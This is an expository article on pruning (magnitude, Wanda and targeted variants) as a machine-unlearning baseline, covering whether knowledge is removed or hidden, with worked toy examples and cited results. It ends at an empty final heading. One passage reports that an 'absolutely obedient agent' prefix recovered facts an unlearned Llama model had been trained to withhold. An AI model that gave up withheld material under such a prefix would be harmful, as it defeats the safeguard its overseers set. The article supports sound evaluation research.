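# Does weight pruning remove knowledge from a model or only hide it? Magnitude and Wanda pruning as unlearning baselines

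## What are pruning and unlearning, and when does knowledge count as removed?

Pruning makes a neural network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose chosen material, such as one person's private data, a copyrighted book or the recipe for a pathogen. Pruning is one of the least compute-intensive ways to attempt this. Researchers who propose more elaborate unlearning methods also use it as a baseline, a simple method that theirs should outperform.

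### Weights, pruning and sparsity

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It computes these probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion weights.

Training sets those numbers. The training program gives the model some text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Pretraining is the long first run of this process. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, starting from the pretrained weights.

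Pruning selects weights by some rule and sets them to zero, so those connections stop contributing. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Wanda, a newer rule, also considers the size of the input each weight receives on some sample text, called calibration data. Neuron pruning removes whole neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. None of these methods requires further training, which is much of their appeal.

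Engineers developed pruning to compress models, and compression succeeds when the smaller model retains the larger one's knowledge. People who use pruning for unlearning instead want the model to lose some of that knowledge.

### Two measures and a reference model

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "unlearning" to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and most of the early work to privacy law. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a person can demand that a company delete their data after the company has trained a model on it. The forget set contains the examples the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep.

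Researchers then report forget accuracy, which is accuracy on questions about the forget set, and retained utility, which is performance on everything else. Lower forget accuracy means more apparent forgetting. Both measures are needed, because setting every weight to zero would give low forget accuracy but destroy the model's utility, while leaving the model unchanged would preserve its utility without removing anything.

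How low should forget accuracy go? Usually not to zero. The surest way to get a model free of some data's influence is to train again from scratch without that data, and the formal definitions judge every cheaper method against the model that would result. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, give the general form. Let $\Theta'$ be the model after unlearning and $\Theta_R$ the model retrained on the retain set, here meaning all the training data except the forget set. Unlearning is exact if the two have the same probability distribution, and approximate if

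$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \le \tau,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the distribution, Dist for some measure of distance and $\tau$ for the tolerance. (Distributions come in because training involves chance: two runs with different random seeds end at different weights.) Retraining a large language model for each deletion request costs far too much, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, so practical methods aim at the approximate version.

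The retrained model can do surprisingly well on material it has never seen. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions and answers about invented authors, leaving out 5% of the material. They then had the model predict the missing answers one token at a time, given the correct earlier tokens, and it got 61% of the tokens right. Presumably much of any answer is grammar or repeats the question, and a model can predict those parts from its general knowledge of English. On this measure, a pruned model that scores 61% already matches one that never learned the facts. A score of 20% would mean that pruning had also damaged other abilities.

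### Why a deleted weight need not mean a deleted fact

Pruning intuitively seems to remove knowledge rather than hide it. A model trained to refuse certain questions may still have every fact it had before. Pruning instead sets some of the model's weights to zero, and nobody can recover the old values from the zeros. It also involves no training, so it doesn't teach the model to refuse.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, describe knowledge as entangled across millions or billions of parameters, so deleting a handful of weights may not delete a fact. They also report experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model produced unlearning just as well as changing the regions that supposedly held the material. If that holds generally, a fall in forget accuracy is poor evidence that a method has located the fact, and the remaining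 weights may hold enough information to rebuild it.

Surveys disagree about methods that locate the relevant neurons and prune them. Ren and colleagues classify these methods as suppression rather than removal. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) rates "locate-then-unlearn" methods high for both preserving utility and robust forgetting. However, that rating covers a mixed group of methods, of which pruning is only one, and the survey includes no experiments of its own, so the rating is weak evidence about pruning in particular.

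A wrong answer does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge. Chen and colleagues audited a Llama model after training it to say "I don't know" about 30 public figures. The training had reduced the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.794 to 0.456, but a prefix telling the model to play an absolutely obedient agent raised the overlap to 0.805. The model could still produce facts that the original questions no longer elicited. The prefix does not always help. When the same model had unlearned by gradient ascent (training that pushes its error on the forget set up), the prefix lowered the overlap further, from 0.274 to 0.157. None of these models had been pruned, but wrong answers from a pruned model call for the same caution.

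A route can also fail inside the model. Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next layer. Kim and colleagues took hidden states from a model that had learned about the invented authors and put them into the matching layer of a model that had not. Accuracy rose from 0.61 to 1.00. The second model's remaining layers had not been trained on the facts, so the hidden states must already have contained the complete answer, which those layers only had to turn into words. The experiment involved no pruning, but it suggests that zeroing weights in the late layers could spoil the output while the earlier layers still compute the right answer.

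### Removed or hidden

When we evaluate pruning, knowledge counts as removed if the pruned model can recover it no more easily than a model that never had it could learn it. If the model no longer shows the behaviour but can recover it more easily than that, the knowledge is only hidden.

Both definitions have to be comparisons. Ren and colleagues describe an attack that optimizes a model's numerical input directly, rather than its words, and can extract "forgotten" answers even from models that never saw them, so extracting an answer this way does not show that the weights held it. Quick relearning is similarly ambiguous. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that, without a reliable baseline, a count of fine-tuning steps cannot settle whether the information was hidden or removed. Yoon and colleagues include a baseline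 in their test by treating recovery as a sign of lingering influence when a retrained reference model does not show it too.

Deeb and Roger also offer a stricter definition. Take a question that nobody could settle by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure fully removes the information if and only if

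$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In plain terms, had the true answer been 1949, the weights after unlearning would look no different, chance aside. Computing this for a real model is hopeless, so they estimate it by fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts and checking whether other, independent facts come back. For facts from pretraining, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every method they tried, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. Pruning was not among the methods.

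A reader commenting on Roger (2024), *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, imagined a magical scalpel that cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The cut might leave a hole of exactly the right shape, so that a little fine-tuning on Harry Potter text would restore all of the knowledge. The reader asked whether the information would then have been there all along. The question is especially relevant to pruning, which leaves literal holes by setting weights to zero. Roger replied by asking how confident anyone could be that an attacker couldn't recover the contents from such a hole.

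Under the comparative definition, the knowledge in this case counts as hidden, because the model recovers it more easily than a model that never read the books could learn it. That seems right if fine-tuning restores facts that were not in the fine-tuning text, since those facts can only have come from the weights. It is less clear if the model only learns what the text teaches faster. The weights might then have kept some useful structure but not the facts, and the comparative definition would be stricter than the one based on mutual information.

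For knowledge from pretraining, a model trained without the forget set usually does not exist, and nobody will pay to train one. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as a smaller retraining study or the last checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set, provided that researchers say what the substitute fails to capture.

### The quarrel over the word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset, judged against a model retrained without that data. Teaching a model to refuse, or making it worse at a class of questions, would need another name. Triantafillou and colleagues agree that the word is overloaded, but they call dataset deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, of which the forget set is only a sample. Their reference model never trained on any instance of the concept.

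The two references can behave very differently. If we delete two pictures of circles from a training set full of circles and retrain the model, it has perfectly "untrained" those pictures but "unlearned" nothing, because it still recognizes them.

Others doubt that such a strict standard is necessary. Ren and colleagues think suppression may be enough for many commercial uses, if the material no longer appears under expected conditions. Yoon and colleagues accept this when the aim is only to control outputs. They answer the objection that retraining a large model is infeasible by saying that difficulty is no reason to redefine the goal. When judging pruning, the label matters less than the choice of reference model, and that choice depends heavily on the test.

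### The tests and the rival methods

TOFU contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Experimenters first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors appear nowhere else, making a never-trained reference takes little compute, and the two references above are nearly the same for facts about a given author. Yoon and colleagues criticize several later papers for using TOFU without the retrained model. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on freshly fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from pretraining.

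WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each has four options, so chance is 25%, and a score near that level after unlearning counts as success. The knowledge comes from pretraining, and the test has no reference model retrained without it. Researchers often use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects, to measure retained utility.

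The usual alternatives to pruning are gradient-based unlearning methods, which train the model further to lower its performance on the forget set. GradDiff (gradient difference) raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Deeb and Roger write its loss as $-L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ weights retention. NPO (negative preference optimization) treats the forget-set answers as bad examples and makes them less likely than they were under the original model. Li and colleagues cite a proof that NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than plain gradient ascent. PO (preference optimization) trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I do not know the answer" to its original answer.

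### Three procedures that share the name "baseline"

Undirected pruning doesn't use the forget set. It ranks weights by size, or by Wanda's score on ordinary sample text, and deletes the lowest. Any fall in forget accuracy is a side effect of general damage, so it needs to be compared with the fall in the model's other abilities.

Targeted pruning deletes weights or neurons because they matter to the forget set, so it is itself an unlearning method. For example, Li and colleagues describe DEPN, a 2023 method that scores each neuron by how much its activity contributes to the probability of a piece of private text.

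In the remaining case, the experimenter uses a pruning score only to choose a mask, which is a list of selected weights, and deletes nothing. The experimenter then trains the selected weights with a method such as GradDiff or NPO and freezes the rest. WAGLE (2024) builds such masks from the gradients of the forget and retain losses, and magnitude or Wanda scores can be used instead. Because the selected weights get new values rather than zeros, a good result is evidence about which weights to train, not about the effect of deleting them.

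## How do magnitude pruning and Wanda choose weights, and how are they aimed at a forget set?

A pruning rule gives every weight a score and deletes the weights at one end of the ranking. Wanda's score depends partly on the text run through the model, so Wanda can be aimed at a forget set.

### Magnitude pruning

Nearly all the weights of a large language model sit in its linear layers. A linear layer turns one list of numbers into another by means of a grid of weights, the weight matrix. Each row of the matrix produces one output and each column belongs to one input, so the weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies input $j$ on its way into output $i$:

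$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j.$$

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value, $S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|$, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. The rationale is that a weight close to zero adds little to the weighted sum, so setting it to zero should change little. The scores can be computed without any text or running the model.

For example, suppose a row has four weights: $w_1 = 0.9$, $w_2 = 0.2$, $w_3 = -0.5$ and $w_4 = 0.1$. (Real rows have thousands.) At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning deletes the two with the smallest absolute values, $w_2$ and $w_4$.

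The reasoning behind magnitude pruning works if the inputs are all about the same size. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Wanda, shows the problem with a neuron that has two inputs. If the input to the smaller weight is much larger than the other input, the smaller weight may contribute most of the output, and magnitude pruning deletes it anyway. The paper cites earlier work by Dettmers and colleagues showing that such uneven inputs are normal in language models above roughly six billion parameters. A few positions in the hidden state carry values about 100 times larger than the typical one, and setting them to zero badly damages the model's predictions. A weight of 0.01 on one of those inputs contributes about as much as a weight of 1 on an ordinary input.

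### Wanda's score

Wanda, short for "weights and activations", corrects for the size of the inputs. Its score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values that input $j$ takes over all the tokens of the calibration data, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$, the norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The formula follows from asking how much the output changes when a single weight goes to zero. On token $t$, the weight $W_{ij}$ adds $W_{ij}x_j(t)$ to output $i$, so without it the output shifts by exactly that amount. If we square the shifts, add them up over the calibration data and take the square root, we get

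$$\sqrt{\sum_t \big(W_{ij}\,x_j(t)\big)^2} = |W_{ij}|\sqrt{\sum_t x_j(t)^2} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

Suppose the calibration data has four tokens and the input to $w_3$ is 1 on each of them. The norm of that input across the tokens is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Deleting $w_3 = -0.5$ shifts the output by 0.5 on every token, so the norm of the output change is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25} = 1.0$. This equals the weight's magnitude times the input norm, $0.5 \times 2$.

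If the four inputs have norms of 1, 8, 2 and 3 on general text, the Wanda scores are 0.9, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.3. At 50% sparsity, Wanda deletes $w_1$ and $w_4$ and keeps $w_2$, which magnitude pruning had deleted. It deletes $w_1$, the largest weight in the row, because the input to that weight is so small.

The correction makes a large difference on a real model. Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, to 50% sparsity and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. The intact model scored 5.68, the Wanda-pruned one 7.26 and the magnitude-pruned one 17.29.

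### Where the derivation stops being exact

The derivation covers the deletion of one weight, and pruning deletes many at once. If $D$ is the set of weights deleted from row $i$, the squared change in the output is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j \in D} W_{ij} X_j \Big\rVert_2^2 = \sum_{j \in D} S_{ij}^2 \;+\; \sum_{j \neq k \in D} W_{ij} W_{ik}\, (X_j \cdot X_k).$$

The first sum contains only Wanda scores. Wanda ignores the second, which depends on how the inputs vary together. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero, and removing the lowest-scoring weights changes the output as little as possible. In the four-weight row, Wanda's choice then changes the output by $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.95$, and magnitude pruning's choice changes it by about 1.63. Wanda's choice is better for this row even if the inputs are correlated, because its change is at most 1.2 and magnitude pruning's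 is at least 1.3. With correlated inputs, however, Wanda's choice isn't always better. For example, if two inputs are always equal and have weights of 0.5 and $-0.5$, their contributions cancel, so removing both weights leaves the output unchanged, yet both can have high scores.

Unlike Wanda, SparseGPT takes the correlations into account and adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the deleted ones. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) names the two as the most widely used pruning methods for language models. Sun and colleagues show that dropping the correlations from SparseGPT's score, along with a small constant added for numerical stability, leaves the square of Wanda's score. They trace this shortcut to Optimal Brain Damage, a 1980s pruning method that ignored the same kind of cross terms. However, Optimal Brain Damage estimated how a deletion would affect the whole network's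 training error, whereas Wanda's score measures only the effect on the output of the layer being pruned.

That last difference is the bigger concern for unlearning. A high Wanda score means that deleting the weight changes one layer's output a lot, but that change may not reach the model's answer, and the weight may not help store a fact. The hidden-state experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that a weight in the later layers might score highly on the forget set only because it helps put an answer into words.

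### Which weights compete with each other

Which weights are pruned depends on their scores and on which weights are ranked together. Magnitude pruning usually ranks all the weights in a layer, or in the whole model, together. Wanda ranks each row separately and deletes the same share from every row, so each output loses the same fraction of its incoming weights.

Sun and colleagues tried several groupings on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity. The table gives the perplexity for three of them.

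| Weights ranked within | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| the whole layer | 17.29 | 7.95 |
| one row (same output) | 13.41 | 7.26 |
| one column (same input) | 8.86 | 8.86 |

Magnitude pruning and Wanda rank the weights within a column in the same order. Those weights all multiply the same input, so that input's norm scales all their Wanda scores equally.

In the magnitude column, three procedures that all count as "magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity" differ by almost a factor of two in the damage they do to ordinary prediction. The usual default, ranking weights within the layer, does the most damage, so a new unlearning method that beats it may only have beaten a poor choice of grouping. The 2:4 pattern, which allows at most two nonzero weights in every four consecutive ones, lets some chips compute faster. It keeps sparsity at 50% but raises Wanda's perplexity from 7.26 to 11.53. Unlearning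 doesn't benefit from the faster arithmetic, so there is no reason to accept the extra damage in an unlearning baseline.

Pruning the same share of weights from every row suits general prediction, but it may not suit preserving facts. *F-WANDA* (2026) argues that some outputs carry a disproportionate share of a model's stored facts, and that Wanda is wrong to prune their rows at the same rate as the rest. To compress a model without losing facts, it proposes shifting deletions between rows, using one extra backward pass (a computation of how the model's error responds to each output). If the argument is right, the fixed share also hinders unlearning, because a row unrelated to the forget set must lose as many weights as a row that matters to it.

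### The calibration data and the cost

Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web text. Each passage filled the model's context window, so the full set came to about 260,000 tokens for the first LLaMA models. The text needs no labels and need not come from the model's training data. Wanda goes through the model once, from the first layer to the last. After pruning a layer, it measures the inputs to the next layer with the pruned one in place. It leaves the surviving weights unchanged.

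Computing Wanda's scores and sorting them takes little computation. For a matrix with $c$ rows and $b$ columns, and $a$ tokens of calibration data, *Thanos* (2025), which proposes a rival method, gives the running time as $O(ab + cb\log b)$. The first term covers the norms and the second covers sorting the rows. Sun and colleagues computed Wanda's scores for all of LLaMA-7B in 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT's. For the 65-billion-weight model, the times were 5.6 and 1,353 seconds. These times exclude running the text through the model, which both methods require. Wanda is popular as a baseline largely because it takes so little computation and is therefore easy to add to a table of unlearning results.

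Wanda also works with very little text. With a single passage instead of 128, its perplexity on LLaMA-7B was 7.66 rather than 7.26. Sun and colleagues suggest that the size of an input is much easier to estimate than the full table of correlations that SparseGPT uses. Needing little text is useful for unlearning because the forget set may be tiny. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 question-and-answer pairs.

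The kind of text also seems to matter less for Wanda than for SparseGPT. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity with several calibration sets. Benchmark scores ranged from 39.99 to 58.78 under SparseGPT, but only from 34.01 to 38.45 under Wanda. The paper attributes this to Wanda using the text only to measure inputs, while SparseGPT also uses it to adjust the surviving weights, though it notes that the narrower range doesn't prove this. The choice of text can still matter under Wanda, since two of the calibration sets gave scores almost 14 points apart on Qwen2.5-7B.

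Some abilities depend more on the choice of calibration text than others. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) averaged results over three pruning methods and two levels of sparsity. Accuracy on sentiment classification and on ARC-E, a set of easy science questions, varied considerably with the calibration text, while the ability to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing held up about equally well with any of the texts. So even pruning that isn't aimed at a forget set affects some abilities more than others, and WMDP looks more like ARC-E than like sentence comparison.

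A score that barely changes with the text is useful for compression but a concern for unlearning. If one passage of web text gives nearly the same result as 128, the relative sizes of the inputs are probably in large part a fixed property of the model. Inputs that are large on the forget set would then mostly be large on other text too. These experiments tested compression, so they are only weak evidence of how much the norms change between general web text and a particular forget set.

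### Turning the rule around

Compression deletes the weights with the lowest scores because they matter least to the model, but unlearning has to delete weights with high scores on the forget set because they matter most to the material to be forgotten.

Magnitude pruning cannot be aimed at a forget set this way because its score does not depend on data. Deleting the weights with the highest scores would remove the largest weights in the model, which the model uses for every kind of text. In the four-weight row, these would be $w_1$ and $w_3$ for any forget set.

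Wanda can be aimed at a forget set by using that set as the calibration data. Suppose the same four inputs have norms of 1, 1, 6 and 3 on the forget set, and the earlier general text is the retain set.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Input norm, retain set | 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Wanda score, retain set | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Input norm, forget set | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
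| Wanda score, forget set | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

On the forget set, $w_3$ now has by far the highest score, so we delete it first. This reverses ordinary Wanda, which deletes the lowest scores. If we measured the inputs on the forget set but still deleted the lowest scores, we would delete $w_2$ and $w_4$, keeping the weight that matters most to the forget set and losing the one that matters most to the retain set. "Wanda calibrated on the forget set" could describe either procedure, even though they have opposite effects.

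Even in this simple example, deleting $w_3$, the weight that matters most to the forget set, also substantially changes the output on the retain set. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the row's output has a norm of about 3.15 on the forget set, and the deletion changes the output by 3.0. On the retain set, the norm is about 2.11 and the deletion changes the output by 1.0, which is nearly half.

The problem is likely to be worse on a real model, because a few inputs are enormous on all text. Weights on those inputs will tend to score highly on the forget set, as they do on any text, and deleting them would hurt the whole model. Answering the forget set's questions also takes general skills, such as reading English and following a format, so the weights that handle grammar score highly along with those that hold the facts. Targeted pruning therefore needs a second score, measured on the retain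 set, and a rule for combining the two. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *WAGLE* that ordinary pruning scores have the opposite gap, since they reflect a weight's usefulness but leave out its influence on forgetting.

### Set difference

One way to combine the scores is to make two lists for each row. The first contains the top $q$% of weights by forget-set score and the second the top $p$% by retain-set score. The rule deletes every weight on the forget list that isn't also on the retain list:

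$$D = \mathrm{top}_{q}\big(S^{\text{forget}}\big) \setminus \mathrm{top}_{p}\big(S^{\text{retain}}\big).$$

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed this rule in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* to separate the weights behind one behaviour from those behind a model's general abilities.

In the example, $w_3$ has the highest forget-set score, followed by $w_1$. The two highest retain-set scores belong to $w_2$ and $w_3$. The result depends heavily on how long we make the lists.

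| | Retain list: top one | Retain list: top two |
|---|---|---|
| Forget list: top one | deletes $w_3$ | deletes nothing |
| Forget list: top two | deletes $w_1$ and $w_3$ | deletes $w_1$ |

With one weight on each list, the rule works as intended. With two on each, it keeps $w_3$, whose forget-set score is three times its retain-set score, and deletes $w_1$, whose two scores are equal. This happens because the rule checks only whether a weight made each list, not how far apart its scores are. $w_3$ narrowly makes the retain list with a score of 1.0, while $w_1$ misses it at 0.9. Rows with thousands of weights also have borderline cases, but the choice there is less stark than in this row of four.

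The rule also doesn't fix the sparsity in advance. The forget list holds $q$% of the row, the retain list holds $p$%, and the rule keeps any weight on both lists. The share deleted therefore lies between $q - p$ and $q$ percent (or between zero and $q$, if $p$ is larger than $q$). If the two rankings are nearly the same, the rule keeps most of the forget list, and forgetting may look weak because hardly anything was deleted. A fair comparison with ordinary Wanda has to use the sparsity the rule actually reached, which can't be calculated from $p$ and $q$ alone.

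### The ratio, and why the weight cancels

The other obvious combination is to divide the forget-set score by the retain-set score and delete the weights with the highest ratios. This does use the gap between the scores. But both contain the same weight, and it cancels:

$$\frac{S^{\text{forget}}_{ij}}{S^{\text{retain}}_{ij}} = \frac{|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X^{\text{forget}}_j \rVert_2}{|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X^{\text{retain}}_j \rVert_2} = \frac{\lVert X^{\text{forget}}_j \rVert_2}{\lVert X^{\text{retain}}_j \rVert_2}.$$

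Only the ratio of input norms remains. For the four inputs it is 1, 0.125, 3 and 1, so the rule deletes $w_3$. The ratio does not depend on the row index $i$, so every other row of the matrix also loses its third weight, whether that weight is large or tiny. The rule therefore removes whole columns rather than individually chosen weights.

The effect of deleting a column depends on the matrix. Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block with one matrix that computes the activity of a set of neurons and another that passes that activity on. In the second matrix, each column contains all of one neuron's outgoing weights, so deleting the column disconnects the neuron. The first matrix still computes the neuron's activity, but nothing uses it, so the effect is the same as neuron pruning. In a matrix that takes the hidden state as its input, deleting a column cuts that matrix off from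 one position of the hidden state, but other parts of the model can still use that position.

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) explicitly prune neurons by such a ratio in *Dissecting Language Models*. One of their importance measures, the root mean square of a neuron's activity, gives the same ranking as the ratio of norms.

An experiment that chooses whole neurons tests a form of neuron pruning, not Wanda's way of ranking individual weights, even if a paper reports it as "targeted Wanda". Choosing whole neurons isn't necessarily a mistake, since the facts may well correspond to neurons.

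### Keeping the weight in the score

Two published rules compare forget and retain norms without letting the size of the weight drop out altogether.

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) prunes the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. To remove Van Gogh's style, it uses pairs of prompts, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", and computes Wanda scores separately for the Van Gogh prompts and the plain ones. It deletes a weight if its Van Gogh score is in the top $k$% of its row and is higher than its plain score. The weight cancels in the second condition, so that condition only tests whether the input is larger for the Van Gogh prompts. The first condition still depends on the size of the weight, and it determines which rows lose their connection to that input.

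In the four-weight row this rule deletes $w_3$ and nothing else, however large we make $k$. The scores of $w_1$ and $w_4$ are the same on both sets, and $w_2$ scores lower on the forget set. The rule therefore avoids the mistake that set difference made with two weights on each list. (Chavhan and colleagues call the weights they delete "skilled neurons", but they delete single weights, so this is not neuron pruning.)

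An image model needs one more step because it cleans up random noise over many rounds, 50 in this case, and its inputs differ in size from round to round. Chavhan and colleagues compute a separate mask for each of the early rounds, usually the first ten, and delete any weight that appears in at least one mask. This removes about 0.12% of the model's weights. Compression usually deletes hundreds of times as many, but it starts with the weights that matter least.

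Comparing the two scores directly favors the set with more text, because the norm sums over tokens and so grows with the amount of text. If the retain text is four times as long as the forget text but otherwise similar, its norms are twice as large, and a weight must matter twice as much per token to the forget set for its two scores to be equal. Chavhan and colleagues avoid this by using the same number of prompts for both sets. With language data, where forget sets are often small, the experimenter has to divide each norm by the square root of the number of tokens. Set difference and ranking by ratio don't need this correction, because it would scale every score in a list by the same factor and leave the order unchanged.

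For language models, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, propose Forget-Retain Pruning. They take the ratio of norms and multiply it by the weight once, so nothing cancels:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{\lVert X^{\text{forget}}_j \rVert_2}{\lVert X^{\text{retain}}_j \rVert_2}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{\lVert X^{\text{retain}}_j \rVert_2}{\lVert X^{\text{forget}}_j \rVert_2}.$$

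(A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) $F$ is high for large weights on inputs that matter more to the forget set, and $R$ is high for large weights on inputs that matter more to the retain set. They then replace each value by its rank within the row, with the highest value getting the highest rank, and combine the ranks:

$$S_{ij} = \mathrm{rank}(F_{ij}) - \beta\,\mathrm{rank}(R_{ij}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{rank}(|W_{ij}|).$$

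The rule deletes a fixed share of the weights in each row, starting with those that have the highest combined score. A larger $\beta$ protects the retain set more. The $\lambda$ term favours deleting large weights, so that the deletions have a real effect on the model. Standard magnitude pruning does the opposite and deletes the smallest weights.

In the example, $F$ is 0.9, 0.025, 1.5 and 0.1, and $R$ is 0.9, 1.6, about 0.17 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\beta = 0.15$, one of the values that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues use, the combined scores are 2.55, 0.4, 3.7 and 1.85. Deleting a quarter of the row correctly removes $w_3$. Deleting half also removes $w_1$, which ranks second because it is a large weight, even though its input is no larger on the forget set than on the retain set. When $\beta$ is above 0.5, the second deletion is instead $w_4$, which contributes little to either set.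 Deleting a fixed share makes the sparsity predictable, which set difference does not do, but it can remove weights that have no particular connection with the forget set.

### Choosing the retain text

All of these rules delete weights whose inputs distinguish the forget text from the retain text, but the two texts may differ in more than the knowledge to be removed. The Van Gogh prompts nearly avoid this problem because the prompts in each pair differ only in style. TOFU comes close, because its questions about the authors to forget and the authors to keep have the same form.

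Pretraining knowledge is harder to target. Suppose the forget set consists of papers on dangerous viruses and the retain set of ordinary web pages. The papers differ from the web pages not only in subject but also in technical vocabulary, citations and sentence length, and any of these differences could make an input larger. The rule might then delete weights used for scientific prose in general. Accuracy on the dangerous questions would fall, while scores on a broad test such as MMLU might drop only slightly, since most of its questions have nothing to do with biology. Harmless biology papers would be a better retain set, though they would also protect whatever the dangerous material has in common with the rest of the field.

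## What does pruning that ignores the forget set do to a model's knowledge?

Two groups that apply the same undirected pruning rule to the same model at 50% sparsity end up with identical models, even if one wants to remove hazardous biology and the other Harry Potter. Undirected pruning could still be useful for unlearning if it degrades knowledge faster than other abilities, or if it happens to degrade knowledge of the forget set faster than other knowledge. Compression researchers have often compared the loss of knowledge with the loss of other abilities, but they have rarely compared losses between bodies of facts, which matters more for unlearning.

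### Recalling a fact and reading it off the page

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion weights to find how many weights they could delete before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. Some tests required facts from pretraining, while others required only information in the prompt.

In the closed-book test, the prompt contains a trivia question and one sample question with its answer, to show the format. The open-book test adds a passage containing the answer. In the overriding test, the passage contains a made-up answer that contradicts the true one, so recalling the fact doesn't help. In the pattern test, the prompt contains 32 short lists of numbers, each with a label, and the model has to label a new list.

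| Test | What the model can draw on | Highest sparsity within 5% of original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | facts from pretraining | 30–40% |
| Open-book | the passage, or memory | 50–60% |
| Overriding | the passage only | 70% |
| Pattern | the labelled examples | 60–70% |

These figures are for SparseGPT. With Wanda, the limits were 30% for closed-book questions, 40% for open-book questions and 50% for the simplest pattern task. Jin and colleagues did not test magnitude pruning.

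The open-book results help rule out the possibility that the pruned models had stopped understanding questions or forgotten how to format an answer, because such models would fail even with the passage. Between about 40% and 50% sparsity, the SparseGPT-pruned models could still read an answer in the passage and repeat it, but they recalled noticeably fewer facts without it. One of them, OPT-30B, improved by 9.7% on the overriding test. Perhaps its memory of the true answer had weakened and interfered less with the made-up one, though nobody tested this.

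Perplexity rises only slightly despite the loss. LLaMA-13B's perplexity rose from 6.6 to 6.8 at 30% sparsity and to 7.1 at 40%. An unlearning paper that measured retained utility only by perplexity would therefore make undirected pruning look more selective than it is.

*Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested magnitude pruning and other methods on Vicuna, a family of chat models built on LLaMA, using the same 5% tolerance. On short factual questions, several methods stayed within the tolerance up to 20–25% sparsity, but none did at 30–35%. When the models also received relevant documents, the limit rose to about 40% for the 7-billion-weight model and 50% for the 13-billion-weight one. The pruned models still wrote fluently but gave wrong facts or irrelevant replies. So a pruned model that has "forgotten" a fact tends to make one up, whereas PO produces "I do not know".

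The effects of pruning are probably not specific to deleting weights. Jin and colleagues also compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained separately on the same amount of text. Going from 30 to 13 billion weights lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, while a model with only 6.7 billion stayed within 5% on open-book questions. They conjecture that the number of weights needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas a small, reusable set may be enough to learn from the prompt. If so, undirected pruning has roughly the same effect as using a smaller model, which would not normally be called unlearning.

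### Do facts always go first?

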